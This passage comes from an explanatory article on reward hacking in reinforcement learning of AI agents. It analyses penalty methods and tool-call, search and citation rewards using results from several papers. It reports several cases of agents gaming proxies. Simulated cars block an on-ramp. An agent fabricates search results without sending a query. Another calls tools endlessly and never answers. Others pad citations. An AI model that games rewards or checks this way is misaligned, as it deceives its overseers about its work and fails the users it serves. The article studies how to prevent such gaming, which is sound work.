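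Restricting the policies helps only in special cases. If the set of policies is finite, useful unhackable pairs always exist. For example, if a robot can clean or skip each of three equally important rooms, a proxy that rewards cleaning two of them is unhackable. A proxy that rewards cleaning only one is hackable, because it can favour cleaning that room over cleaning the other two. *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, a summary by one of the paper's authors, says the finite case probably won't help much in practice, and that the impossibility also applies to the set of all policies sufficiently close to a base policy.

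This is compatible with the case for χ² penalties because the two results use different standards. A proxy is unhackable only if it and the true reward never rank two policies in opposite orders. Laidlaw and colleagues ask only whether the final policy is worse than the base policy. There are always such pairs near a base policy, but an agent can still end up better than it started.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even if it conflicts with the true reward only for behaviour that the agent would never discover. A hackable proxy also doesn't always lead to hacking. They cite an earlier experiment by Pan and colleagues, in which optimising the proxy caused reward hacking in five of nine settings.

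### Experiments with occupancy penalties

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their definition and their penalty in four realistic settings and a small grid world:

- In a traffic simulator, self-driving cars earned reward for average speed, while the true reward was low total commuting time. The cars learned to block a motorway on-ramp, so traffic on the motorway sped up and the cars on the ramp waited indefinitely.
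- In a pandemic simulator, the agent set the level of lockdown, and the proxy left out the political cost of its decisions.
- In the diabetes simulator, the true reward was the patient's health, and the proxy put the cost of insulin first.
- For a chatbot, the proxy was a small model trained to predict human preferences, and a larger, more robust model stood in for the true reward.

In every setting, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimising it without a penalty made the policy worse than the base policy. Here are the median true rewards over five training runs. The two penalty columns use the penalty strength that worked best.

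| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

The case for penalising occupancy is strongest in the diabetes setting, where the KL penalty on actions did no better than the base policy. The advantage of χ² over KL is less clear, because the difference for the chatbot is small compared with the variation between training runs, and in the pandemic setting a KL penalty on the states visited did best, at −10.24. Choosing the best penalty strength also required the true reward, which a designer with only a proxy would not have. None of the settings rewards an agent for tool calls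 or visited pages, so applying the results to count proxies relies on the theory.

Nobody can calculate the occupancy measure of a large model exactly, so the researchers trained a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and used its output to estimate log $L$. They call the whole method Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO).

### Training against the worst case

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same definition of a correlated proxy but use it differently. They consider every reward function that has correlation *r* with the proxy under the base policy, find the one under which the current policy does worst, and train the policy to do better on it. This "max-min" problem has an exact solution for the worst reward, which gives a sharper bound. Writing *g* for the proxy gain,

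$$\text{true gain} \ge r g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$$

This bound follows from splitting the true reward into a part proportional to the proxy and a remainder, the reverse of the earlier split. The remainder is uncorrelated with the proxy, so the part of the policy change that produced the proxy gain cannot affect the remainder, which is why the bound subtracts g² from χ². In the page example, the mix of long runs and a few loops achieves 69% success. This bound guarantees about 69%, compared with 60% for the earlier one.

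Some algebra shows that the two bounds are positive for exactly the same policies, so the new one doesn't certify any additional policy as better than the base policy. It does give a better estimate of how large the gain must be, and it changes which policy training favours.

In their experiments, Liu and colleagues report better worst-case results than ORPO. The improvement in actual true reward is mixed:

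| Setting | Base policy | ORPO | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 |
| Chatbot | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 |
| Grid world | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 |

ORPO did better in three of the five settings, though it had the advantage of tuning on the true reward. Some of the robustness also came from training the second network for longer, which made ORPO's policies less likely to enter states the base policy never visited. A variant that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features reached −9.90 in the pandemic setting, the best result there. This variant also shows which features a policy is most vulnerable on, which could help a designer repair the proxy.

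The worst-case scores improved, but from a very low starting point. With the base policy scored as zero, the chosen max-min policies had worst-case scores of −268 in traffic, −63 in the pandemic, −1.7 in the diabetes setting and −1.4 in the grid world. The theory therefore did not guarantee that any of them would beat the base policy, although all four did.

### What a designer would need to know

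Both methods depend on *r*, which a designer cannot calculate without true labels for some runs. In the traffic setting, max-min training beat the base policy with *r* set to 0.3 or 0.4 but did worse at every other value tested from 0.1 to 0.9. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate value, or labelling a sample and calculating a confidence interval. With 100 labelled runs and a measured correlation of 0.40, the standard interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.55. The sample would also have a 90% chance of containing no loops, so the designer would probably not discover them by reading those runs.

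The base policy limits what the agent can gain. Laidlaw and colleagues can guarantee a nearly optimal result only if the base policy is itself nearly optimal. In the pandemic setting, their best penalised policy closed about a fifth of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward, compared with about 86% in the diabetes setting. They also prove that, for any imperfect correlation, there are tasks where some policy beats the base policy on both the proxy and the true reward, yet no policy is guaranteed to improve on the base policy.

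Suppose that once in 10,000 runs, the page agent goes straight to three authoritative pages, a strategy that succeeds 95% of the time. Moving entirely to that strategy gives a χ² of 9,999, ten times the figure for the loop. The penalty depends only on how unusual the behaviour is, and the page count gives the agent no reason to prefer three good pages to eight ordinary ones.

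## Rewarding tool calls

Researchers who reward tool calls usually limit the reward for extra calls, so that agents don't gain from endless loops like those in the page-count example. Some reward only the first search, and others reward only calls on a reference list. The incentive to make unnecessary calls depends on how much reward the agent would get for one more call.

### A bonus for the first search

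In R1-Searcher, the predecessor of the R1-Searcher++ agent described earlier, Song and colleagues trained in two stages. The first used only 350 questions and ignored whether the answers were right. A run with *n* searches earned

$$R_{\text{search}} = \begin{cases} 0.5 & \text{if } n \ge 1\\ 0 & \text{if } n = 0\end{cases}$$

plus another 0.5 for correct formatting. In the second stage, with about 8,100 questions, the researchers dropped the search bonus and rewarded the F1 score of the answer, minus 2 if the formatting was wrong.

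A second search earns nothing under this formula, so the bonus gives the agent no reason to search repeatedly. The bonus is meant to get the agent to start using the tool, and it no longer distinguishes between runs once every run contains a search. When Song and colleagues skipped the first stage with a Llama model, it never learned to search and answered every question directly. This is a good argument for a temporary bonus, because a reward for right answers can't reinforce searches that never happen. They give no accuracy figure for that version, so it isn't clear how much the bonus improved the answers.

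After the first stage, an agent whose training included the hardest questions searched more than one trained without them. Averaged over three benchmarks, its responses contained the correct answer 60.8% of the time, compared with 58.8% for the other agent. Harder questions can therefore increase searching even when searches aren't rewarded.

The agent also exploited a loophole by sometimes writing the markers that enclose search results and inventing the documents between them, without sending a query. Song and colleagues changed the formatting rules to penalise this. A program that counts searches should count the queries that reach the search engine, since the agent can write anything in its own text.

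### A bonus for every retry

Dao and Le (2025), in *ReZero*, rewarded each search after the first. If a retry is worth *w*, a run with *n* searches earns

$$R_{\text{retry}} = \begin{cases} w\,\max(0,\,n-1) & \text{if the run ends in a well-formed answer}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The condition stops the agent from collecting bonuses by searching until it runs out of space, but the answer only has to be in the right format. An agent that searches eight times and then gives a wrong answer still earns seven bonuses.

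Contrary to the survey's description, Dao and Le say only that the bonus could shrink with each retry, and they give no formula. One simple version would multiply the bonus by a factor δ < 1 each time, for a total of

$$w\,\frac{1-\delta^{\,n-1}}{1-\delta}$$

With δ = 0.5, the total can never reach 2*w*, and the tenth search adds only about 0.004*w*.

To test the bonus, Dao and Le trained two versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about the Apollo 3 mission. The versions differed only in whether retries earned a reward. On 32 held-out passages, accuracy peaked at 46.88% with the bonus, after 250 training steps, and at 25% without it, after 350 steps. Accuracy then fell to zero in both versions, by step 450 with the bonus and by step 700 without it.

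The baseline collapsed too, so the collapse can't be attributed to the bonus. The bonus may have made it happen sooner, but one pair of training runs isn't enough to establish that. Dao and Le suggest overfitting, instability in GRPO or a poor balance between the reward's components as possible causes.

The higher peak is some evidence for rewarding retries. However, the difference is fifteen right answers instead of eight, and the researchers picked each version's best point in training using the same 32 passages. They also deliberately degraded some search results during training, which made retries more useful than they might otherwise be. They leave open whether the agent learned to reword failed queries or simply to keep searching.

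### Why a small coefficient may not help

A designer who worries about padding might make the bonus very small. As the Kepler example showed, though, even 0.01 per call determines the advantages when every answer in a GRPO group is wrong. Making the bonus ten times smaller changes nothing, as in these four wrong runs that earn only a bonus for each call:

| Calls | Bonus at 0.01 per call | Advantage | Bonus at 0.001 per call | Advantage |
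|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | −1.34 | 0.001 | −1.34 |
| 2 | 0.02 | −0.45 | 0.002 | −0.45 |
| 3 | 0.03 | +0.45 | 0.003 | +0.45 |
| 4 | 0.04 | +1.34 | 0.004 | +1.34 |

The standard deviation shrinks along with the bonus. If run *i* makes $n_i$ calls and earns $a + c\,n_i$, where *a* is the same for every run in the group, then

$$A_i = \frac{(a + c\,n_i) - (a + c\,\bar n)}{c\,\sigma_n} = \frac{n_i - \bar n}{\sigma_n}$$

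Here $\bar n$ and $\sigma_n$ are the mean and standard deviation of the number of calls. The coefficient *c* cancels out.

Software usually adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so a bonus loses its effect if it is small enough. If the constant is 0.0001, a bonus of 0.0001 per call gives the longest run an advantage of about 0.71 instead of 1.34. Not dividing by the standard deviation is more reliable, since a bonus of 0.01 per call then gives the longest run an advantage of only 0.015.

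Groups in which every answer is wrong can be common. If an agent gets a question right one time in ten, about 66% of its groups of four and 19% of its groups of sixteen will contain no right answer. If it succeeds one time in a hundred, 85% of its groups of sixteen will be all wrong. More searching might well help on such hard questions, but the agent gets the same bonus whether or not a search brought it closer to the answer.

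Reducing the bonus for later retries changes the advantages because it changes the relative size of the rewards. With δ = 0.5, runs with one, two, three and four searches get advantages of −1.59, −0.09, +0.65 and +1.03. The run with four searches still gets the highest advantage, but most of the difference between it and the run with one search comes from the first retry.

### Searching more when the answer is wrong

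Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SE-Search*, reward searching in wrong runs and penalise it in right ones. Where *N* is the number of valid queries in a run, their query reward is

$$R_{\text{query}} = \begin{cases} -\max(1, N) & \text{if the answer is right}\\ \min(5, N) & \text{if the answer is wrong}\end{cases}$$

They multiply this by 0.01 and by a factor that falls smoothly from 1 to 0 over the first 150 training steps. A query counts only if it is between 20 and 120 characters long and different enough from the others, so repeating a search earns nothing. Five different but irrelevant queries would still earn the maximum.

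The agent can't gain by answering wrongly on purpose, because a fully correct answer earns a reward of 1 and the query reward never exceeds 0.05. A correct answer with no searches gets the same penalty as one with a single search, so the formula gives the agent no incentive to stop searching altogether.

At the start of training, four wrong runs with one to four valid queries earn the bonuses in the table above. Halfway through the 150 steps, the bonuses are half as large, but the advantages are the same. The schedule is meant to phase the bonus out gradually, but in these groups its effect stays almost at full strength until the factor is close to zero. When every answer is right, the same term favours the run with the fewest queries just as strongly.

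This applies only if the runs tie on every other reward in *SE-Search*. A partly correct answer earns partial credit, and the agent gets 0.1 if the notes it keeps during the run contain the right answer. Either of these can easily outweigh the query reward.

The query reward's contribution to the results is hard to determine. Adding the method for producing short, distinct queries raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 36.3% to 39.4%, and adding the full set of rewards raised it to 41.0%. Li and colleagues changed several things at each step, so neither increase shows the separate effect of rewarding searches in wrong runs.

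### Paying only when searching made the difference

Shi, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Pangu DeepDiver*, use the other runs on the same question to judge whether searching was necessary. If no run without a search got the answer right, but at least one run with a search did, each successful searching run earns an extra 1.0. With $S_i = 1$ if run *i* searched and $C_i = 1$ if its answer was right, the bonus is

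$$B_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S_i = C_i = 1 \text{ and } C_j = 0 \text{ for every run } j \text{ with } S_j = 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An agent can't earn this bonus by searching pointlessly and failing, or on a question that it sometimes answers without searching. The test is less informative when every run includes a search, because the condition holds automatically when there are no search-free runs to compare with.

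Under standard GRPO, however, the bonus has almost no effect. Whenever a group qualifies, all of its right answers come from runs that searched, so they all earn 2 instead of 1, while wrong answers still earn 0. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the doubling. In a group of 14 runs, the size Shi and colleagues used, if three answers are right, each gets an advantage of +1.91 with or without the bonus.

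The bonus can still make the answer count for more relative to the formatting reward. Without the division, the bonus would also double the size of the update on questions where searching seemed necessary. But the version in the paper does little to encourage searching beyond what the reward for right answers already does.

After training, the Qwen2.5-7B agent's search rounds per question rose from 1.85 to 2.51 on the researchers' own benchmark, and its accuracy rose from 27.9% to 37.6%. Since the bonus mostly cancels out, the reward for right answers probably explains most of the increase in searching. Shi and colleagues found that the agent searched more than other models on simple questions, a problem they call "over-searching".

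A bonus for right answers can have a much larger effect if it doesn't depend on the other runs. *DeepEyes* (2025) describes a model that answers questions about images and a reward scheme that encourages the use of visual evidence in successful runs. The simplest bonus of this kind would add a small amount *b* to the reward of every run that used a tool and answered correctly. No run gets the bonus in a group where every answer is wrong, which avoids the problem in the table above. But if all four runs answer a question correctly and only one uses the tool, that run gets an advantage of +1.73 however small *b* is, even though the other three runs show that the tool was unnecessary. The condition in *Pangu DeepDiver* would withhold the bonus in this case.

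Comparing a model's accuracy with and without the tool can show whether its tool calls help. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) retrains DeepEyes with its released code and measures image models' accuracy in both conditions, along with the share of questions on which they call the tool. If a model calls the tool on nearly every question but does just as well without it, training has taught the model to make unnecessary calls.

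### Matching a reference list of calls

Some training questions come with a reference list of the calls needed to answer them, so a program can check whether each call was appropriate. If the list contains $n_{\text{ref}}$ calls and the agent makes *n* calls, *m* of which match, then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{m}{n_{\text{ref}}}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{m}{n}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2m}{n_{\text{ref}} + n}$$

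Recall is the share of the listed calls that the agent made, and precision is the share of the agent's calls that were on the list. F1 combines the two, so calls that aren't on the list lower it.

*One Policy Is Enough* trained Qwen-2.5-7B for 100 steps with each of four rewards, without first showing the model worked examples. The questions required chains of two to six tool calls, such as finding a compound's database number and then using it to look up the molecular weight. The agent rewarded only for recall made 18.33 calls per question.

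| Reward | Calls per question (3.15 needed) | Repeated calls | Runs without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of calls, including arguments | 18.33 | 49.6% | 97.0% |
| F1 of tool names | 3.13 | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| F1 of calls, including arguments | 3.06 | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| F1 of tool names, plus values in the answer | 3.16 | 3.9% | 0.0% |

Training with recall as the reward raised recall, the share of required tools that the agent named, from 86.17% to 98.25%. But precision fell from 85.09% to 19.70%, and the agent almost never answered the question. With the F1 of calls as the reward, recall was lower, at 89.98%, but precision was 94.33% and every run finished.

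A question that needs three calls can illustrate why the agent stopped answering. The rewards run from −1 to 1, as in the experiment.

| Run | Calls | Matches | Gives an answer | Recall reward | F1 reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | 3 | 3 | Yes | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| One mistake | 3 | 2 | Yes | +0.33 | +0.33 |
| Tries everything | 18 | 3 | No | +1.00 | −0.43 |

The recall reward treats the first and last runs as equally good. An agent that isn't sure which tools it needs does better to try them all than to risk missing one. The agent never gains by answering, because that ends the run and any chance of another match.

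Adding precision to the reward was enough to prevent this. All three F1 rewards kept the average number of calls within 0.1 of the number needed.

### When the reward ignores the answer

Even the F1 reward for calls depends only on the calls, so the agent can earn the full reward and then report the results wrongly. The researchers measured the accuracy of final answers separately with the pass rate, the share of 200 test questions that GPT-4o-mini judged to be answered correctly. Supervised training here means imitating worked examples that end in a complete answer.

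| Training | Qwen-2.5-7B: tool F1 | Qwen-2.5-7B: pass rate | Llama-3.1-8B: tool F1 | Llama-3.1-8B: pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.62 | 54.0% | 51.25 | 24.5% |
| Supervised | 93.54 | 65.5% | 94.75 | 69.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.11 | 60.0% | 94.47 | 62.5% |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 95.76 | 68.5% | 95.93 | 64.0% |

Rewarding the right calls improved the answers of both untrained models, but supervised training alone improved them more. For Llama, supervised training led to a pass rate 7 points higher, although the two methods' tool F1 scores were almost identical. The researchers think this is because the worked examples showed the models how to report a result and the reward did not.

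When Llama was trained with reinforcement learning after supervised training, its tool F1 rose by about one point, but its pass rate fell from 69.5% to 64.0%. The fall amounts to 11 questions out of 200 and could be chance, so this isn't a clear case of the proxy and true success moving in opposite directions. The same sequence raised the pass rate for Qwen-2.5-7B and for a smaller Qwen model.

The researchers did not report a pass rate for the agent trained on recall alone. If that agent failed to answer 97% of the time, its pass rate was at most about 3%, because a missing answer counts as wrong.

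Adding the answer to the reward doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Half the score for the fourth reward in the first table came from the share of the tools' returned values that appeared exactly in the final answer. This reward was the least stable of the F1 rewards. Only 57% of the numerical values matched exactly, but 92% were within 1%, so the reward often penalised agents for harmless rounding.

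### Partial credit for names and arguments

Early in training, an agent may choose the right tool but get the arguments wrong. Partial credit lets it learn from such attempts. But if the designer gives separate points for the tool name, the argument names and the argument values, the agent can earn points with the wrong tool. For example, an agent that looked up the boiling point of compound 258 would get credit for the compound number even if the question asked for its molecular weight.

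Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *MATCH*, avoid this by making each level of credit depend on the previous one. The agent earns 0.4 for the right tool, another 0.3 if the argument names are also right, and a final 0.3 if the values are right too. The reward is

$$R_{\text{tool}} = \frac{1}{n_{\text{ref}}}\sum_{i=1}^{n_{\text{ref}}} s_i, \qquad s_i \in \{0,\ 0.4,\ 0.7,\ 1\}$$

where $s_i$ is the score of the agent's call that best matches reference call *i*. The boiling-point lookup scores 0, and the right lookup for the wrong compound scores 0.7.

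The gating seems to help. On API-Bank, a benchmark of tool use, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.19% with the gated reward, 65.33% with an additive one and 64.82% with an all-or-nothing one. Credit for tool names alone gave 64.15%, and adding credit for argument names raised this to 69.51%. The exact weights mattered less, since seven allocations all gave between 69.32% and 72.50%.

Like the recall reward in the chemistry experiment, this formula neither rewards nor penalises extra calls, but training didn't make the model call tools indiscriminately. On tests where no available tool was suitable, it correctly made no call 80.39% of the time, up from 62.66% before training. One likely reason is that Liu and colleagues trained on single steps, with the earlier conversation supplied in the prompt. The agent could still have added unnecessary calls within a step, but it couldn't prolong a run to collect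 more matches. The result doesn't show that the reward would be safe for an agent that decides when to stop.

### Leaving room for extra calls

An F1 reward penalises the first call that isn't on the reference list, even if it was sensible. An agent working with unfamiliar files, for example, may need to list a folder's contents before opening anything. Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, allow some extra calls before the penalty starts. Their agents work with 20 simulated services, including a bank, a calendar and a file system. The main reward for covering the reference steps is a form of recall, and they add

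$$R_{\text{efficiency}} = -\alpha\,\frac{\max(0,\,n - B)}{B}, \qquad B = n_{\text{ref}} + \lceil \beta\, n_{\text{ref}} \rceil$$

where *B* is the number of calls the agent can make without penalty. They set both α and β to 0.5, so a task that needs four calls has a budget of six.

The penalty is mild. It has a weight of 0.15 in the total reward, so each call over the budget in a four-call task lowers the reward by 0.0125. Completing one more of the four steps adds 0.125 through the coverage reward alone. The agent could therefore make up to ten calls over the budget to complete that step without reducing the sum of these two terms. A separate term, with a weight of 0.2, measures the share of the agent's calls that use a tool on the reference list, so irrelevant calls lower the reward further.

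The researchers retrained Qwen3-4B with no slack and with no penalty, and tested it on three benchmarks of tool use:

| Version | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty with slack | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| Penalty without slack | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |
| No penalty | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |

On two of the three benchmarks, the penalty without slack did worse than no penalty. This fits the idea that some extra calls are useful, but the evidence is weak because the 6.6-point drop from removing the slack could be noise. In another experiment, Abdelaziz and colleagues used a different language model to generate the training data, and the same agent's BFCL score fell by 6.4 points, from 29.0 to 22.6. They described the results of that experiment as within noise.

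### Rewarding an agent for starting sub-agents

Some agents can start copies of themselves or other agents to work on parts of a task at the same time. Starting a sub-agent is a kind of tool call, and an agent that has never done it may need encouragement, as the Llama model did with searching. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), the developers of Kimi K2.5 trained its coordinating agent with the reward

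$$r = r_{\text{perf}} + \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}}$$

The first term rewards success on the task, and the second encourages parallel work. The third, related to finishing, guards against the agent starting sub-agents that do nothing useful, a failure the same survey calls "pseudo-parallelism". The developers reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so by the end only success on the task counted. This resembles the temporary search bonus in R1-Searcher.

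*SwarmBench* (2026) compares how several finished models coordinate sub-agents when prompted to do so. Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once, on average, but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. The number of sub-agents running at once is therefore a poor guide to how much time they save. Because the models differ in many other ways, the comparison can't show whether Kimi's training reward caused its preference for parallel work.

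## Counting visited pages and cited sources

A designer who distrusts tool-call counts might count pages instead, because a research agent is supposed to consult sources and any page could be one. But "number of pages" can mean at least five different things, and each can produce a different count from the same log.

### Five counts from one log

Suppose an agent working on the Kepler question opens pages with these ten requests and then answers "Würm".

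| Request | Site | Page address | What the agent took from the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Encyclopedia | /kepler | Kepler came from Weil der Stadt |
| 2 | Encyclopedia | /kepler | Nothing |
| 3 | Encyclopedia | /kepler?from=search | Nothing |
| 4 | Encyclopedia | /weil-der-stadt | The town lies on the Würm |
| 5 | Encyclopedia | /weil-der-stadt?view=print | Nothing |
| 6 | Town council | /visitors | Nothing |
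| 7 | Town council | /visitors | Nothing |
| 8 | Astronomy museum | /planetary-motion | Kepler's three laws |
| 9 | Astronomy museum | /telescopes | Nothing |
| 10 | Travel guide | /tuebingen | Nothing |

The agent sent ten requests to eight distinct addresses on four sites. It read three pages, two of which support the answer. All the text that a tool returns goes into a language model's input, so in this example a page counts as read only if the agent's next step uses something from it.

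The eight addresses lead to only six pages, because requests 3 and 5 return the same content as requests 1 and 4. A program could remove everything after the question mark before comparing addresses, but on many sites that part determines what the page shows.

An agent can raise these counts in different ways. Here is what happens if it adds ten more requests of one kind:

| Extra requests | Requests | Addresses | Sites | Pages read | Supporting pages |
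|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Repeats of /kepler | 20 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| New variants of the /kepler address | 20 | 18 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Unread pages on ten new sites | 20 | 18 | 14 | 3 | 2 |
| Irrelevant pages on ten new sites, each discussed and cited | 20 | 18 | 14 | 13 | 2, or 12 if every cited page counts |

The counts further to the right are harder to inflate but take more work to calculate. A program can get the first three from the addresses alone. To count pages read, it has to compare the agent's text with the page, and to count supporting pages, a person or program has to judge whether a page supports a claim.

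Rewarding the number of supporting pages can encourage padding even when the count is accurate. The Kepler question needs two facts, and citing ten more pages that give his birthplace would raise the count from 2 to 12 without making the answer much more reliable.

### Penalising similar queries

Designers can also require the searches themselves to differ. Lu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepDive*, trained search agents with a penalty for repetitive queries. They treat each query as a set of words and measure the overlap between two queries as the number of words they share divided by the number of different words they contain together (the Jaccard similarity). For a run with *T* queries, the average overlap is

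$$S = \frac{1}{T(T-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\frac{|q_i\cap q_j|}{|q_i\cup q_j|}$$

and the reward is $r - 0.1\,S$, where *r* is 1 for a correct answer in a correctly formatted run and 0 otherwise.

For example, an agent might search for "Johannes Kepler birthplace", "Kepler birthplace town" and "river Weil der Stadt". The first two queries share two of their four distinct words, so their overlap is 0.5. The third shares no words with either. The average overlap over the three pairs is about 0.17, and the agent loses about 0.017. If all three queries were identical, it would lose 0.1.

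Lu and colleagues compared training with and without the penalty on a fixed sample of 266 BrowseComp questions. Late in training, the penalised agent was about 20% more accurate and made about 14% fewer tool calls. The 20% is presumably relative, since their finished 32-billion-parameter agent answered only 12.0% of the sample correctly. That would make the difference about two percentage points, or five questions. The penalty seems to have removed some wasted searches without hurting accuracy, but the evidence that it improved accuracy is weak.

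Word overlap is a rough measure of redundancy. An agent can search for the same fact twice without repeating a word, as with "Kepler birthplace" and "where was the astronomer born". Searches for different facts can also overlap, as with "Würm river length" and "Würm river source", which have an overlap of 0.5. The penalty also doesn't depend on which pages the agent opens, so it could open one page ten times without being penalized.

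Because *S* is an average, an agent can reduce the penalty by searching more. Two identical queries give *S* = 1 and a penalty of 0.1. If the agent adds eight queries that share no words with any other, only one of the 45 pairs matches, so *S* falls to about 0.02 and the penalty to about 0.002. The fall in tool calls suggests that this didn't happen on a large scale in DeepDive. The incentive would be strongest in groups where every answer is wrong, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the factor of 0.1, just as it cancels a small bonus per call.

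Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their agent still "over-searches". They also used the number of calls to select answers rather than as a reward. When the agent attempted each question several times, choosing the answer that took the fewest calls gave 24.8% accuracy, compared with 18.8% for choosing the most common answer and 12.0% for a single attempt. They suggest that the agent stops early when it is confident. As in the logs discussed earlier, a low count can predict success without causing it.

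### Arriving at the right address

Another approach is to check whether the agent reached a particular page. WebArena, a widely used test of web agents on self-hosted shopping, forum, coding and map sites, does this for some tasks. *WebChoreArena* (2025) describes WebArena's three kinds of check: comparing the agent's answer with a reference answer, comparing the final address in the browser with a reference address, and looking for an expected change on a page.

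The page address is a good test when the task is only to reach a page, as in the WebArena task "Open my todos page". Another task asks for the number of successful orders in each month from January to May 2023, and an agent that only opens the right report has not answered it. *WebArena-Verified*, ServiceNow's documentation for a corrected release of the benchmark, reports that the original check could pass an agent on a task that required data even if the agent reached the correct page but never retrieved anything.

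The corrected release requires the agent to state whether it retrieved data, changed something or only navigated, and to return any data in a fixed format. It also checks a recording of the browser's network traffic. The statement is weak evidence, because the agent could learn during training to write whatever passes the check, but guessing the correct monthly order counts would be much harder.

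An address check can also fail an agent that completed the task. Many tasks have several valid routes, which may end at different addresses. The reference address may also be wrong. *Surfer 2* (2025) corrected 71 WebArena tasks, including one whose reference address specified the wrong sort order. An agent that sorted the list correctly would presumably have failed that task.

Two audits from 2026 indicate roughly how often WebArena's checks reject good runs. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) reviewed GPT-5.5's failures in four set-ups on a 165-task version of the benchmark. The agent kept a structured memory of its progress in all four set-ups, and in two it also had a written guide to the steps that similar tasks require.

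| Set-up | Action limit | Successes, automatic check | Successes after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 15 | 49 | 58 |
| Memory and guide | 15 | 49 | 61 |
| Memory | 25 | 43 | 57 |
| Memory and guide | 25 | 51 | 63 |

The automatic check missed between 9 and 14 successes in each set-up. These errors can distort comparisons. With memory alone, the agent seemed to complete six fewer tasks when the action limit was raised from 15 to 25, but after review the difference was only one. False failures commonly occurred because the agent got a valid result but then stopped or answered in a way the check didn't accept.

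*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 150 runs marked as failures on five benchmarks. Five of the 23 WebArena runs (21.7%) had actually succeeded, although with so few runs the 95% confidence interval is about 10% to 42%. The audit found no wrong verdicts among 24 failures on WorkArena, a test of office tasks that checks the records an agent has created or changed. Checking the stored result may be more reliable than checking text or addresses, but 24 runs are too few to establish that.

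Neither audit separates address checks from WebArena's other checks, and both covered only failures, so they can't be used to estimate how common false passes are. False passes certainly occur. In preliminary tests for *Environment Maps* (2026), checks like WebArena's original ones passed runs with formatting errors and invented information that a full inspection of the network traffic caught. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a false pass in answer checking, in which a language-model judge accepted travel times of 45 and 8 minutes although the correct total was 63.

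*StructAgent* (2026) validated a different kind of check by counting its errors in both directions. A language model judged 150 runs on Mind2Web, another web benchmark, from screenshots and a list of actions. Compared with human labels, it wrongly passed 7 runs and wrongly failed 14. The errors partly cancelled out, so the measured success rate was only 4.7 points too low. Reviewing only the failures would have corrected the 14 wrong failures but left the 7 wrong passes, making the success rate 4.7 points too high.

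Some benchmarks check the pages an agent visits along the way as well as the last one. *WebCanvas* (2024) introduced Mind2Web-Live, a set of 542 tasks on live websites in which an agent is scored on "key nodes", states it must pass through to complete the task. If a step changes the URL, the check can require an exact match, require particular text in the URL, or compare the meaning. If the URL doesn't change, the check uses what the agent clicked or typed.

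On a train-booking site, an exact address match might reject a correct address because it lists the date before the destination. A partial match that only looks for "to=Stuttgart" would accept a search for the wrong date. These errors matter more if the match is used as a training reward, because the agent then has an incentive to find matching addresses even when they don't help with the task.

### Citations and supported claims

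An agent writing a research report has no single correct page to reach, so a designer might count the report's citations instead. This count could be a reasonable proxy for quality in ordinary reports if careful writers cite more. But once the agent is rewarded for the count, it can double its score by adding a second link to every sentence.

*Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark for agents that search the web and write up what they find, checks whether cited pages support the claims in an answer instead of counting the pages. A language model makes this judgment from the claim, the page's text and a screenshot of the page. If the page is irrelevant, invalid or inaccessible, the claim counts as unsupported.

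With checks like these, a designer can score a report in several ways. Here are two invented reports on the same question:

| Report | Citations | Claims | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| B | 60 | 40 | 16 | 40% |

Report B has six times as many citations as report A. It also has more supported claims, but the reader has to find them among 24 unsupported ones. Report A has a higher share of supported claims, but an agent can maximise that share by making a single safe claim. A designer who uses the share therefore also needs to check whether the report covers what the user asked for.

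A cited page can also support an answer without having been used to produce it. An agent could write "Würm" from memory, then search for a page that mentions the river and cite it. The citation would be accurate and useful to a reader, but the search would not have influenced the answer. If the agent had remembered the wrong river, it might have searched in the same way for a page that seemed to agree.

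### Tool-call hacking

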